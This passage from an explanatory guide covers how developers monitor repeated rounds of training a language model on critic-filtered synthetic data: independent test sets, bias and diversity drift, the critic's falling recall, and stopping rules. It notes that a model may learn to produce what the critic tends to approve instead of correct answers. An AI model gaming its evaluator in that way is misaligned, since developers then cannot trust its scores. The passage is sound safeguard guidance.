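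DeepSeek's automated labelling of proofs, described earlier, carries this risk. Collecting new gold labels in every round, including some for items the old critic accepted, would limit the drift.

### What to monitor and when to stop

The most important safeguard is a test set with gold labels that the critic did not help choose or label. The developer should test the model on it after every round and report the results by topic, because the average can improve while one topic gets worse. If the critic's approval rate keeps rising while accuracy on this test set levels off or falls, the model is probably learning what the critic tends to approve.

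The test has to be large enough to detect the change. If a model answers 90% of 400 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Using the same questions in every round makes comparisons more precise. But choosing the best of many rounds favours lucky results, so the developer should keep a second set of questions for a final check of the chosen model.

Overall scores may not reveal the first problems. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes language models retrained repeatedly on synthetic text. Demographic bias grew before scores fell on MMLU or on a test of identifying people's occupations from their biographies, and even while the models were getting better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when the researchers kept updating the same model. A developer could measure bias in a similar way in each round, along with the accuracy for each group.

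The developer should measure variety separately, using measures such as OpenAI's keyword count and the counts by topic and difficulty described earlier. Each batch should be compared with the original data as well as the previous batch, because a loss of 3% per round looks small but compounds to about 26% after ten rounds.

The critic's miss rate and false-alarm rate need measuring again as the model changes. As training removes the errors it can find, the critic will miss a larger share of those that remain. Its recall could be 60% in the first round and much lower by the fifth, even if the critic has not changed. Experts therefore need to check accepted items in every round.

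The developer should decide on a stopping rule before the first round. A reasonable rule is to stop when the independent test has not improved for two rounds, or when accuracy on any important topic or group falls by more than chance would explain. The developer can then return to the best earlier model, which requires saving every version and its training data. In the digit experiment, a rule based on how well the generator accounted for unseen real digits would have stopped training soon after round 15, while a rule based on how the images looked would have let it continue.

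Further rounds are worthwhile only if they add new information, such as fresh real data, newly labelled errors, or a check against an outside source. Stricter filtering with the same critic does not add any.
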